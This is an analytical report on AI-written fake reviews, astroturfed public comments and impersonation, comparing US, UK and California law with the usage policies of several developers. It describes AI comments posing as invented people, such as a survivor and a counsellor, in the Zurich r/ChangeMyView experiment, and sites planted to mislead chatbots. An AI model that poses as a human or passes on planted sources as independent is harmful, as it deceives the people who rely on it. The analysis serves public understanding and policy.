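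The FTC's rule doesn't name the makers of writing tools, and it would be difficult to argue that a company like Rytr "creates" or "sells" reviews. The rule defines a consumer review as one that somebody has submitted and a website has published, so a draft on a subscriber's screen is not yet a consumer review. A trade association asked the FTC to drop the publication requirement, but the FTC refused, partly because an unpublished review does not in itself deceive consumers.

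A shop that adds a "write my review" button to its own website could face more legal risk. If the button expanded a customer's five-star rating into an invented story about a shinier coat and the shop published it, the shop would arguably have created a false review. The exemption for websites that merely host reviews would not protect the shop, because it doesn't apply to the ban on creating false ones.

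### The UK's ban

The UK's ban on fake reviews took effect on 6 April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A review is fake under the Act if it "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". As in the United States, the definition depends on whether the review reflects a real experience, so a customer may use a chatbot to describe what happened.

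UK law goes further than the FTC's rule in two ways. It requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, whereas the FTC's rule exempts websites that merely host reviews from the corresponding provisions. UK law also bans offering traders a service for submitting or commissioning fake reviews, or for facilitating either.

| Who | FTC rule | UK Act |
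|---|---|---|
| Private customer who exaggerates | Apparently not covered | Generally not covered |
| Business that fakes its own reviews | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Business that buys fake reviews | Forbidden if it knew or should have known | Forbidden |
| Website that hosts reviews | Exempt if it only hosts them | Must take reasonable steps against fakes |
| Maker of a writing tool | Not named | May not offer traders a service that facilitates fake reviews |

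If a company marketed Rytr's template to British traders as a way to fill their review pages, it would be at real risk of breaching the provision on facilitating. A company selling a general chatbot would be at much less risk. Ferguson's objection could still apply, since a tool that helps customers draft honest reviews also makes false ones easier to write, and the Act does not say how much of a tool's use must be dishonest before selling it counts as facilitating. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban, without first going to court.

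### What the developers' policies add

Only Anthropic and Meta name fake reviews in their policies. Meta's Llama 4 policy bans generating or facilitating false online engagement and lists fake reviews as one form of it. The other four companies use broader wording that would also cover a review by a customer who does not exist.

All six policies would therefore forbid what the heaviest users in the FTC's case appeared to be doing, if they meant to post the results. The policies are less clear about Colin, who liked the shampoo but was careless about whether the details were true. Meta's and Mistral's bans require intent, and OpenAI's "deceit" and SpaceXSI's "falsified" suggest it. Anthropic's rule is mainly about deceptive campaigns, and a single review is hardly a campaign. Google's ban on deceptive actions is the most likely to cover him, because an action can be deceptive even if nobody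 meant it to be.

Ruth breaks none of these rules, though the authorship clauses and OpenAI's sharing policy apply to her review much as they do to a signed column.

The policies matter more for tool makers now that the FTC has withdrawn its order. A company that built a review generator on another developer's model would have to follow that developer's rules, and the developer could end its access without proving in court that a false review had reached a shopper. Meta's word "facilitating" describes such a company especially well, though Meta could not stop the company from running a model it had already downloaded.

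A developer could also act on the volume of requests, which the FTC found in Rytr's records. A single request for a shampoo review doesn't show that the user is lying, but 39,200 reviews of replica goods from one account in a month would be hard to explain honestly. An agency that helped 10,000 real customers might produce a similar total, but it should be able to show what each customer had said about the product.

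### How many reviews AI writes, and whether readers can tell

Estimates of how many published reviews were written by AI are much less certain than Rytr's count of drafts. The Transparency Company, which makes software to detect fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services for a report in December 2024. It judged nearly 14% likely to be fake, and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million, or about 3%. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures depend on its own software and predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

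The two percentages measure different things. A business owner can fake a review without AI, and Ruth's honest review would count as partly AI-written. A rise in the second figure might mean more fraud, or just more customers using AI because they dislike writing.

Even a good detector would make many mistakes when so few reviews are AI-written. If 30 out of 1,000 reviews were AI-written, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 27 correctly and about 10 by mistake. People would have written more than a quarter of the flagged reviews. A website that deleted every flagged review would also remove honest ones like Ruth's.

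In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from fake ones that a model had generated. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, almost the same as guessing. Language models given the same task did as badly or worse. People tended to be too suspicious of positive reviews and were especially likely to accept fake negative ones, so a business could harm a competitor by generating complaints about it.

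This result supports the FTC's original claim that shoppers can't protect themselves by reading carefully, though it does not show how often they encounter such reviews. Meng and colleagues concluded that review sites need reliable ways to verify that reviewers bought the product. Requiring proof of purchase would stop most of the 39,200 handbag reviews, because each would require a sale, but it would not stop Colin's review, since he has a receipt for the shampoo.

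## Astroturfing: AI-written comments that simulate public support

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject two rules meant to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 public comments opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C. that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". When the district's staff contacted some of the people named on the comments, three replied that they knew nothing about the comments.

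### What happened at the air district

According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold and set rising targets for electric models. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign against the rules. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer when reporters asked who had paid for the campaign.

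It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) initially reported that CiviClick's AI-powered platform had generated them. After publication, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI had not written this campaign's letters, though other campaigns were using the tool. He cited confidentiality agreements in declining to explain how the company had produced the comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the first version of the article, without his denial, so the original claim still circulates.

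The evidence about consent is thin too. Takemura reports that the district's staff contacted 172 people and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment, and three had no knowledge of one. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) accurately says that a majority of respondents denied sending comments, but that majority was three people. The share of the 172 names used without permission could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who didn't reply had sent a comment, to almost 99%, if none of them had. The district said it could not draw a conclusion from so few replies, and Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten.

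Staff also found oddities in the emails. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. It is hard to believe that anyone who knew the agency had read that email before it was sent. Several emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, which could be innocent if the platform sends mail on behalf of its users.

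Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times the comments almost certainly influenced the decision. The rules would have passed if two votes had changed, so even a modest influence could have been decisive. But the board was also under other pressure. Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost, and one board member gave cost as the reason for voting no.

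The board sent the proposals back to a committee and set no date to reconsider them. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules. In April 2026 campaigners were still calling for an investigation.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people also denied sending emails that air regulators had received in their names through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. CiviClick had also helped produce those emails.

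### Anthropic's clauses on deceptive campaigns

A consultant who used Claude to run a campaign like the one in Los Angeles would be subject to Anthropic's usage policy. The November 2026 version has six clauses on deceptive campaigns, which together cover the signatures, the money, where the text appears and the software that produces it.

The clause that names astroturfing forbids customers from inventing personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations, or impersonating real ones, to mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it. A customer clearly breaches it by sending the board letters in the names of residents who never agreed, or by writing as "Southland Families for Affordable Heat" if no families belong to the group. But the clause does not cover every way of exaggerating support. A consultant who gets 20,000 real people to sign something they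 have barely read may give the board a false idea of how strongly they feel, but he has not invented or impersonated anyone.

Anthropic also forbids customers to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of content meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers. This can apply even when every signature is genuine. If a gas company paid for the letters and the consultant presented them as the work of a few concerned neighbours, the board would not know who had organised the letters, even though the neighbours might believe every word.

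The sponsorship clause is less clear about groups that simply don't mention their sponsors. The word "intentionally" exempts a group that forgot to mention a grant. However, many advocacy groups never list their donors in a letter and wouldn't consider this concealment. Anthropic doesn't specify how prominently a sponsor must be named, or whether a group must name a donor who gave to its general funds rather than to the campaign.

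Another clause bars customers from distributing content through fake or "ostensibly independent" websites, outlets or accounts to hide its common source. If the consultant published one article opposing the rules on eight local news sites that he secretly owned, a reader who saw it on three of them would think that three newsrooms had reached the same view, even if everything in the article was accurate. News agencies also supply one story to many papers, but they put their name on it.

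Anthropic's policy also forbids customers to manipulate search engines and AI systems by planting content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. Say the eight sites also carry pages claiming that heat pumps fail in older houses. A homeowner asks a chatbot whether this is true, and the chatbot searches the web, finds the eight sites and tells her that several independent sources confirm it. She never visits the sites, so she can't notice that they share a design or a postal address. The policy would not stop a gas company from publishing the same pages on its own website, under its own name, and hoping that chatbots cite them, though a false claim about heat pumps might breach other rules.

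The remaining two clauses are aimed at suppliers. One forbids customers to build, improve, maintain or contribute to tools "designed to facilitate or enable deceptive campaigns". A programmer who used Claude to fix a program that opens fake accounts would breach this clause, even if she never sent a message herself. The other forbids customers to market, sell or raise money for any of these practices as a product. That would also cover a salesman who used Claude only to write the brochure for a service whose messages were typed by hand.

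Much depends on the word "designed", which raises the same difficulty that divided the FTC over Rytr. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" messages and unlimited subject lines. Randomised wording makes it harder for an agency to see that letters have a common origin. But an honest campaigner may also want variety, because a member with asthma and a member with an old boiler have different things to tell the board. If such a tool ran on Claude, Anthropic would have to infer its purpose from how the company sold it and what customers did with it.

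Anthropic's rule against automated messages sent at scale to voters or officials that hide their artificial origin comes closest to requiring disclosure of the use of AI. An air board's members are public officials, so letters to the board that Claude wrote and software sent might breach this rule even if every named person had agreed to them. But Anthropic defines neither "automated" nor "at scale". Whether a letter has an artificial origin is also debatable once a resident has read it, agreed with it and pressed "send".

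At Google, Meta, Mistral and SpaceXSI, the general bans on deception, falsified endorsements or false engagement that cover fake reviews would also cover a campaign with forged signatures.

### Banning campaigning or banning deception

OpenAI's usage policy forbids "political campaigning" and "lobbying" whether or not they deceive anyone. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

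Under this definition, a candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that she will give herself, brainstorm slogans or summarise polls for her staff. She may not use it to write campaign emails or posts, decide which voters should receive which message, or run a chatbot that talks to voters. The same limits apply to a volunteer unconnected to her official campaign. OpenAI forbids messages tailored to particular people or groups "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Its examples also include fake voter letters, fake comments and other astroturfing, though its ban on deceit would cover these even outside an election.

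A rule about water heaters is not a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, so comments to the air district fall outside the definition of campaigning. They might count as lobbying, which the help page mentions but does not define. Lobbying ordinarily means trying to influence officials' decisions, which describes one resident's letter to the board as well as a consultant's 20,000 letters. OpenAI surely doesn't mean to stop the resident. It lets people get help with remarks they will deliver themselves, so she could read a ChatGPT draft aloud at the board's meeting. An organised letter campaign is much closer to the usual meaning of lobbying, and a cautious group would assume that OpenAI forbids it.

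Anthropic's blanket ban, which it lifted in September 2025, was at least explicit about lobbying. Its June 2024 policy defined lobbying as actively influencing the decisions of officials, legislators or regulatory agencies on policy matters, including by communicating with them directly. Read literally, the policy prohibited a resident from asking Claude to help her write to the air board about her own water heater. It was still in force when the board voted in June 2025, so if Claude had written the 20,000 comments, all of them would have broken it, including those whose named authors had agreed.

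Both companies have justified their bans by pointing to how new the technology is. OpenAI wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company is keeping the ban on scaled campaign messaging while voters, policymakers and campaigns develop norms for AI in politics. On 20 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, OpenAI repeated the ban.

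Anthropic likewise thought its broad ban was appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content might influence democratic processes. It announced the narrower rules in August 2025 in response to users' complaints, but called those risks "still prominent". The companies broadly agree about the danger but disagree about whether precautions should still restrict people who aren't deceiving anyone.

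Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies now also differ on targeting. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it would continue to prohibit uses that involve "voter and campaign targeting", but its November 2026 section on democratic processes has no clause specifically on targeting. A campaign that used Claude to choose which voters should receive an honest leaflet might therefore comply, provided it followed Anthropic's rules on personal data. OpenAI's policy plainly forbids using ChatGPT for this.

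OpenAI's approach is hardest on honest groups with little money. A trade association that wants its members to write to a public agency can pay a consultant to draft, adapt and translate its appeal. A tenants' group with 4,000 members and two volunteers running it could use a chatbot for much of that work, but this would probably count as lobbying, which OpenAI bans. Individuals benefit from such help too. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, AI drafting tools may be especially valuable to people who face barriers to participation, including people with disabilities. A ban on lobbying is also unlikely to deter a consultant who is prepared to forge signatures.

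One argument for a blanket ban is that large numbers of honest letters can mislead officials too. Clevinger said that CiviClick had approached more than half a million people and generated over 20,000 messages, or about one for every 25 people. If only one in 500 would have written a letter unaided, the board would have received about 1,000 comments from a public with the same opinions. Officials who are used to a handful of comments might take the larger number as a sign of much stronger feeling, even though the only difference was that writing took less effort.

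A ban on messages produced at scale is also easier to apply. OpenAI can often tell from a request that a user wants hundreds of campaign emails, but Anthropic has to establish that someone intends to deceive, which is seldom clear from a request for a letter. Honest advocates who use Claude can't be sure how much they must disclose about their donors and how they drafted their messages.

Neither argument is conclusive. Form letters and online petitions made it easier to contact officials long before chatbots did, and an agency can allow for that if it knows the comments come from an organised campaign. A campaign that hides its organiser is more dangerous, and both companies forbid at least some forms of it.

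### One letter, then 600 versions, then borrowed names

A tenants' group opposes rules on gas heaters because it expects landlords to pass on the cost. It asks Claude for a 200-word letter to the air board and emails the draft to its 4,000 members. Six hundred of them read it, agree with it and send it under their own names.

The board receives 600 identical letters. Its staff can group them with simple software and accurately report that 600 people have endorsed one text. The letters don't mention AI, but few officials assume that the person who signed a form letter wrote it. Anthropic's policy appears to allow such a campaign as long as the group does not hide who runs it or pays for it. OpenAI's policy probably does not, because it bans lobbying.

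The volunteers then worry that the board will dismiss a form letter, so they ask for 600 versions with different openings, arguments and tones. Each member still sees one version and approves it before it goes out. The signatures are as genuine as before, but the board now appears to have heard from 600 people who each decided independently to write. At three minutes per letter, its staff also now need 30 hours to read them all. Members in a hurry may approve versions with invented details, such as a heater that broke down last winter.

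Anthropic's clauses don't fit this practice well. The members are real people who have agreed to sign, so the clause on astroturfing doesn't obviously apply. The clause on hiding a common source is closer, but it concerns fake or "ostensibly independent" accounts, and the members' email accounts belong to separate people. Anthropic could argue that a letter composed by the group isn't the independent message it appears to be. The rule on automated messages might also apply, depending on how much each member had to do.

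The reason the letters vary ought to matter. If the group had asked each member three questions and told Claude to build the letter around the answers, the letters would differ because the members' circumstances did, and the board would learn something from the 600th letter that it hadn't learned from the first. If the group only wants to disguise a form letter, the variation gives the board no new information and hides the letters' common source, which the board would want to know. A line at the foot of each letter naming the group would remove most of the deception without changing the rest of the text.

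The board is still not persuaded, so one of the volunteers sends letters in the names of the other 3,400 members. She reasons that they joined a group with a well-known opinion on heaters, and most of them may agree with it. But 85% of the letters now carry the names of people who never authorised them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid this as impersonation. AI contributes very little here, since she could have forged the same signatures with the original form letter and a spreadsheet.

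| What the group does | What the board may get wrong | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 members sign the same letter | Very little | Allowed if the group is open about its backers | Probably forbidden as lobbying |
| 600 members sign letters varied to look unrelated | Whether the letters are independent | Arguably forbidden | Probably forbidden as lobbying |
| The group adds 3,400 names without asking | How many people took part | Forbidden | Forbidden |

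Disputes about consent are often harder to judge. In New Mexico, residents complained that their names had falsely appeared on letters supporting air permits for a data centre, after canvassers for the project had approached them, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Someone who tells a canvasser that the town needs jobs has not necessarily agreed to a letter about air permits. A group might also claim consent because its membership form allows it to "speak on your behalf". Neither company's usage policy explains what counts as permission. The best evidence of consent is that the person saw the text and chose to send it.

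### California's law on comments to agencies

California has since passed a law against using AI to fake public participation in government. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it will probably take effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to "knowingly use artificial intelligence to falsely represent" that a natural person appeared before a government agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The section containing the ban does not itself set a penalty.

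The law also specifies that AI systems are not persons or members of the public under the state's rules on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI in their own dealings with an agency, as long as the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. A tenant who signs one AI-drafted letter is well within that limit, but having an AI agent send the agency a new letter every hour would exceed it.

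Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office promoted the bill by citing reports that public relations firms had used software to overwhelm officials with emails, some in the names of real residents. Yet the law might not cover a repeat of the South Coast campaign. If Clevinger is right that AI didn't write those letters, a consultant who sent similar ones without permission would not have used AI to misrepresent anybody, unless AI had done some other part of the work. Prosecutors would then have to rely on laws against fraud or identity theft, which apply to forged letters whether or not AI wrote them.

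Agencies may also use a verification tool to detect AI use in comments, but this would be a poor way to find forged ones. Even a perfect tool would flag a letter that a disabled tenant had honestly written with a chatbot's help, and would pass a human-written form letter signed with a stolen name.

### Checking with the people named

A developer can see the requests that produced a set of letters, but not whether the people named on them agreed. OpenAI has teams that look for covert influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, and it has regularly published findings since February 2024. Such a team might notice an account that asks for 600 versions of a complaint about water heaters, but someone would have to ask the tenants to find out whether the complaint came from 600 of them.

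New Mexico's environment department has begun to do this. By August 2026 it had learned that about 42 of the more than 17,500 comments on the data centre's permits might be fraudulent, including some submitted in the names of public officials. KSFR does not report that AI wrote any of them. The count is probably too low, because most people never look for their own names in a public record. The state's attorney general opened an investigation in July.

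Anyone who comments with an email address now receives an automatic message asking them to confirm the comment or report that they did not authorise it. If the tenants' group had used its members' real addresses, the message would probably have exposed the forgery. If even 5% of the 3,400 members had replied that they knew nothing about the letter, the board would have received 170 complaints.

A more careful forger could enter email addresses he controls and confirm the comments himself. Agencies also have to decide what to do when nobody replies. At the South Coast district, 167 of the 172 people staff contacted never answered. Discarding every unconfirmed comment would exclude people who wrote in good faith but missed the email, while keeping them all would leave some forgeries in the count.

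## Impersonation and invented authors

A transport minister asks an adviser to draft a speech announcing a freeze on rail fares. The adviser writes it with a chatbot, the minister reads and approves it, and her department publishes it under her name. This is ordinary ghostwriting. If the adviser had published the same text under her name without her knowledge, it would have been impersonation, even if she already favoured a freeze, because commuters would wrongly believe that she had decided to announce one.

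Her consent covers only what she agreed to. If she approves a one-year freeze and the adviser changes it to two years before publishing, he has put her name to a promise she didn't make. But she doesn't have to see every text. A press officer with a standing instruction to answer routine questions in her name has her consent even for replies she never reads. It is less clear whether it counts as consent if she learns of an unauthorised speech the next day and says she would have approved it. None of the six policies mentions approval after the fact, and readers were misled in the meantime.

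### Six tests for impersonation

Meta's rule comes closest to being based on consent. The Llama 4 policy forbids "Impersonating another individual without consent, authorization, or legal right", and Meta has used this wording since Llama 2. The policy doesn't define the three terms. The minister's approval of a speech is consent, and the press officer's standing instruction is probably authorisation. "Legal right" might cover someone with power of attorney who writes letters for a person too ill to manage their affairs. Meta's *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy*, for its speech models, applies the same test to a person's "voice or likeness".

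Google's policy forbids impersonating an individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", and the clause doesn't mention consent. It protects the reader, whereas Meta's test mainly protects the person whose name appears on the text. If a minister's adviser posted an invented speech under the heading "AI-generated: the minister did not say this", he would comply with Google's rule even though she never agreed to it. A ghostwritten speech that she approved, with no such notice, would comply only because nobody is impersonating her or trying to deceive anyone.

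Both companies' clauses refer to an "individual", so neither clearly covers a press release forged in the department's name. Their general bans on deception would have to cover it. Anthropic covers "entities" as well as individuals, and separately bans content that "falsely" appears to come from an official, a campaign or a news outlet. That ban wouldn't cover a speech the minister approved, because the speech doesn't falsely appear to be hers.

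SpaceXSI bans "Deceptively impersonating a real person" as a violation of privacy and the right of publicity (a person's control over the use of their identity). It also bans "unauthorized actions on behalf of others", which describes what the adviser did when he published without asking.

OpenAI lists "impersonation" with fraud and scams but does not define it. A separate rule forbids using someone's likeness, including their image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An unauthorised recording in the minister's cloned voice would breach that rule even if the adviser had not meant to fool anyone. A written speech in her style probably would not, because "likeness" usually means how a person looks or sounds.

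OpenAI's policy was clearer in 2023. According to an unofficial copy, it required products that simulated a person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear "simulated" or "parody" label, but exempted chatbots that depicted historical public figures.

Mistral AI gives impersonation as an example of fraud. An adviser who forged a speech to embarrass a minister could argue that this wasn't fraud because no money was at stake, but he would still break Mistral's ban on content intended to deceive.

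| Developer | What the impersonation rule depends on | Does the policy cover an invented author? | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 4) | Lack of consent, authorisation or legal right | Only through other clauses | None in the policy, but researchers may ask |
| Google | Lack of disclosure and intent to deceive | Only through other clauses | Education, documentary, science, art or substantial public benefit |
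| SpaceXSI | Deception about a real person | Yes, as a fabricated identity | None |
| OpenAI | Not defined | Probably, as "deceit" | Case-by-case approval for partners |
| Mistral AI | Fraud | If the text is meant to deceive | None |
| Anthropic | False attribution or a misleading origin | Yes, as a "fake persona" | Clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |

### Parody, pen names and research

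Suppose a satirical website publishes an invented speech in which the minister makes an absurd promise about fares. Google's clause should not apply to it, even without a label, because the writer wants readers to see the joke. Anthropic's policy is stricter, at least as written. It exempts parody only if it is "clearly disclosed", and it doesn't specify whether an absurd text on a well-known comedy site counts as disclosed. A label weakens the joke, but it helps people who see a copied paragraph on social media without the site's name.

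The exemption for satire appears in Anthropic's section on disinformation. Its section on democratic processes also covers fabricated statements attributed to officials, but has no such exemption. The website would be safest labeling the speech.

Pen names raise a different problem because they don't belong to another real person. A novelist who writes with Claude and publishes as "Eleanor Marsh" has invented an author, and Anthropic forbids fake personas that "mislead audiences about [the content's] origin". The exemption for fiction covers her story more clearly than her pen name. But readers know that novelists use pen names, and they can infer almost nothing about her from the name alone. She would mislead them much more by publishing a nursing memoir under that name if she had never worked in a hospital.

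Researchers who want to deceive people usually have to ask the AI company first. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners for specific uses, and may require written terms. Meta invites researchers to send a detailed request if its Llama rules forbid their plans, and considers each request individually. Google says only that it "may" make exceptions on scientific grounds, so a researcher can't be sure of one without asking.

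### When the named author agrees and the reader is still misled

The minister agreed to the use of her name, so no one has misused it, but her agreement doesn't show that readers understand what they have received, since no one asked them.

Suppose a passenger loses two fingers in a faulty train door and receives a personal apology from the minister. Her office used AI to write the letter, and she signed it after glancing at the first line. Because she authorised it, none of the six policies would treat it as impersonation. Yet the passenger may value it, as people value condolence letters, because he thinks she spent time considering what had happened to him.

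A reference letter can mislead an employer about whose judgement it contains. A busy professor agrees to recommend a former student for a job and tells her to write the letter herself. She has a chatbot draft one that places her among the best three students in a class of 60. If the professor checks his records and confirms the ranking, the employer gets a judgement he holds, though the student chose which strengths to mention. If he signs without checking, the employer treats the student's opinion of herself as an independent assessment.

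The professor consented in both versions, so Meta's impersonation clause doesn't apply to either. Google's wording fits a little better, since the student wrote in the professor's voice, disclosed nothing and wanted the employer to take the praise as the professor's own. But calling this impersonation would be odd, because the professor signed the letter. If the ranking is false, SpaceXSI's ban on materially misrepresenting "endorsements" describes the problem more accurately, as do the general bans on deceit. Whether the employer is misled depends on how far the professor formed the judgement himself, which his signature alone can't show.

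### The case of Margaux Blanchard

When the named author is invented, there is no one whose consent is needed. From April 2025, several British and American publications ran articles credited to a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, reported in August that both publications had withdrawn her work over concerns that it was AI-generated fiction. The free-expression charity Index on Censorship concluded that the article it had published "appears to have been written by AI". TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* counts six publications that had used the byline.

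Wired's article about couples who married in online spaces such as the game Minecraft quoted several people who do not appear to exist, according to Tobitt in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The magazine became suspicious when the writer would not supply the details its payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as likely to be human-written, according to Wired's own account, quoted in MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. The Post Millennial's *Media outlets forced to delete AI generated content containing numerous falsehoods* says the tools flagged the text, but Wired is the better source because it ran the tests.

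Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name or which model they used. The Mill's *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* calls it the "likely conclusion" that Blanchard was made up. The failed detection tests also leave some doubt about how much of the Wired article AI wrote, but they are weak evidence because such tools often miss AI text.

If Blanchard was invented, the impersonation clauses at Meta, Google and SpaceXSI don't apply, because each requires a real person or at least another individual. However, SpaceXSI also forbids fabricating "identities", Anthropic's current policy forbids fake personas outright, and OpenAI and Mistral could treat the articles as deceit or fraud. Meta's and Google's authorship clauses would cover a claim to an editor that Blanchard wrote the piece herself.

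The false name probably did less harm to Wired's readers than the invented couples. A real journalist who invented the same weddings under her own name would have misled them just as badly about marriage in Minecraft. If Blanchard had been the pen name of someone who interviewed real couples, readers would have learned something true. The false name mattered mostly to editors, who had no one to question or hold accountable when the story proved false.

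Whether Blanchard existed mattered more at Business Insider, which had published two personal essays under that name in April, one about working remotely as a parent and the other about having a first child at 45. A personal essay is worth reading because the events happened to its author. If Blanchard did not exist, the pregnancy was invented too, and checking the general facts about pregnancy at 45 would not have fixed the essay.

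### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich studied persuasion by posting AI-written comments as invented people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not tell its moderators or users about the experiment until it was over.

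Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another language model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both kinds came from a mixture of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

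For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked one through a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it was harmless.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
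| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as ordinary users' comments. Personalisation added almost nothing, although profiling people was one of the most resented parts of the experiment. The two intervals overlap so much that the true effect of personalisation could be zero or negative.

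The results need some caution, partly because no journal has reviewed them. The draft covers comments on 1,061 posts but excludes 583 that were later deleted, leaving 478. Users may have deleted those posts for reasons related to the replies they got. If the three groups were about equal in size, the finding rests on roughly 70 successful comments. A delta records what someone said during a debate, and the researchers couldn't find out whether that person still held the view a month later.

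The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in total, while the archive released later contains 1,532. The draft, written before the experiment had finished, gives a smaller number that refers to posts.

### The people the comments invented

Many of the comments gave their supposed authors a personal history. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one in which the supposed author describes being a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), also lists the personas of a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

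Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the released archive and found that 657 comments, or 42.9%, adopted an identity. Their definition includes jobs and nationalities as well as traumas, so a comment that began "I work in tech" would count. They used a language model to classify the comments, checked 100 of its decisions about identity, and found no systematic errors.

One reader of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) commented that because anyone on Reddit can use a pseudonym, it made no difference who had written the words. That argument works for a comment about food prices, but not for testimony. A pseudonymous survivor withholds her name but tells the truth about what happened to her, and readers forming a view about sexual violence may reasonably give her account weight. The experiment's invented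 survivor appeared to offer the same kind of evidence, but the account was made up.

It is also doubtful whether the experiment counts as ghostwriting. A researcher read each comment before it was posted, much as a chief executive reads a drafted column, but the researcher was checking for harm and did not intend to stand behind the opinions. No author held the view expressed in the comment by "a Black man".

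### How Reddit and the university responded

The researchers wrote to the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and was considering legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit also improved its automated detection.

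One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation because their claims were "manifestly untrue". Most developers' policies define impersonation more narrowly than this, since the accounts had not used the name of any real survivor or counsellor.

According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had seen the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies, and it was the only one with AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

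After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including consulting online communities. It initially defended publication, saying the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. The researchers then decided not to publish.

### The developers' rules at the time

The experiment appears to have broken the rules of all three companies whose models the researchers used, but mostly rules other than those against impersonation.

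Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1 banned impersonating "another individual" without consent, which does not cover an invented survivor because no real person is being impersonated. The next two items on the list, a ban on presenting the model's output as human-written and a ban on "false online engagement", apply much more clearly. A comment that opens with its supposed author's childhood implies that a human wrote it, even if it never says so.

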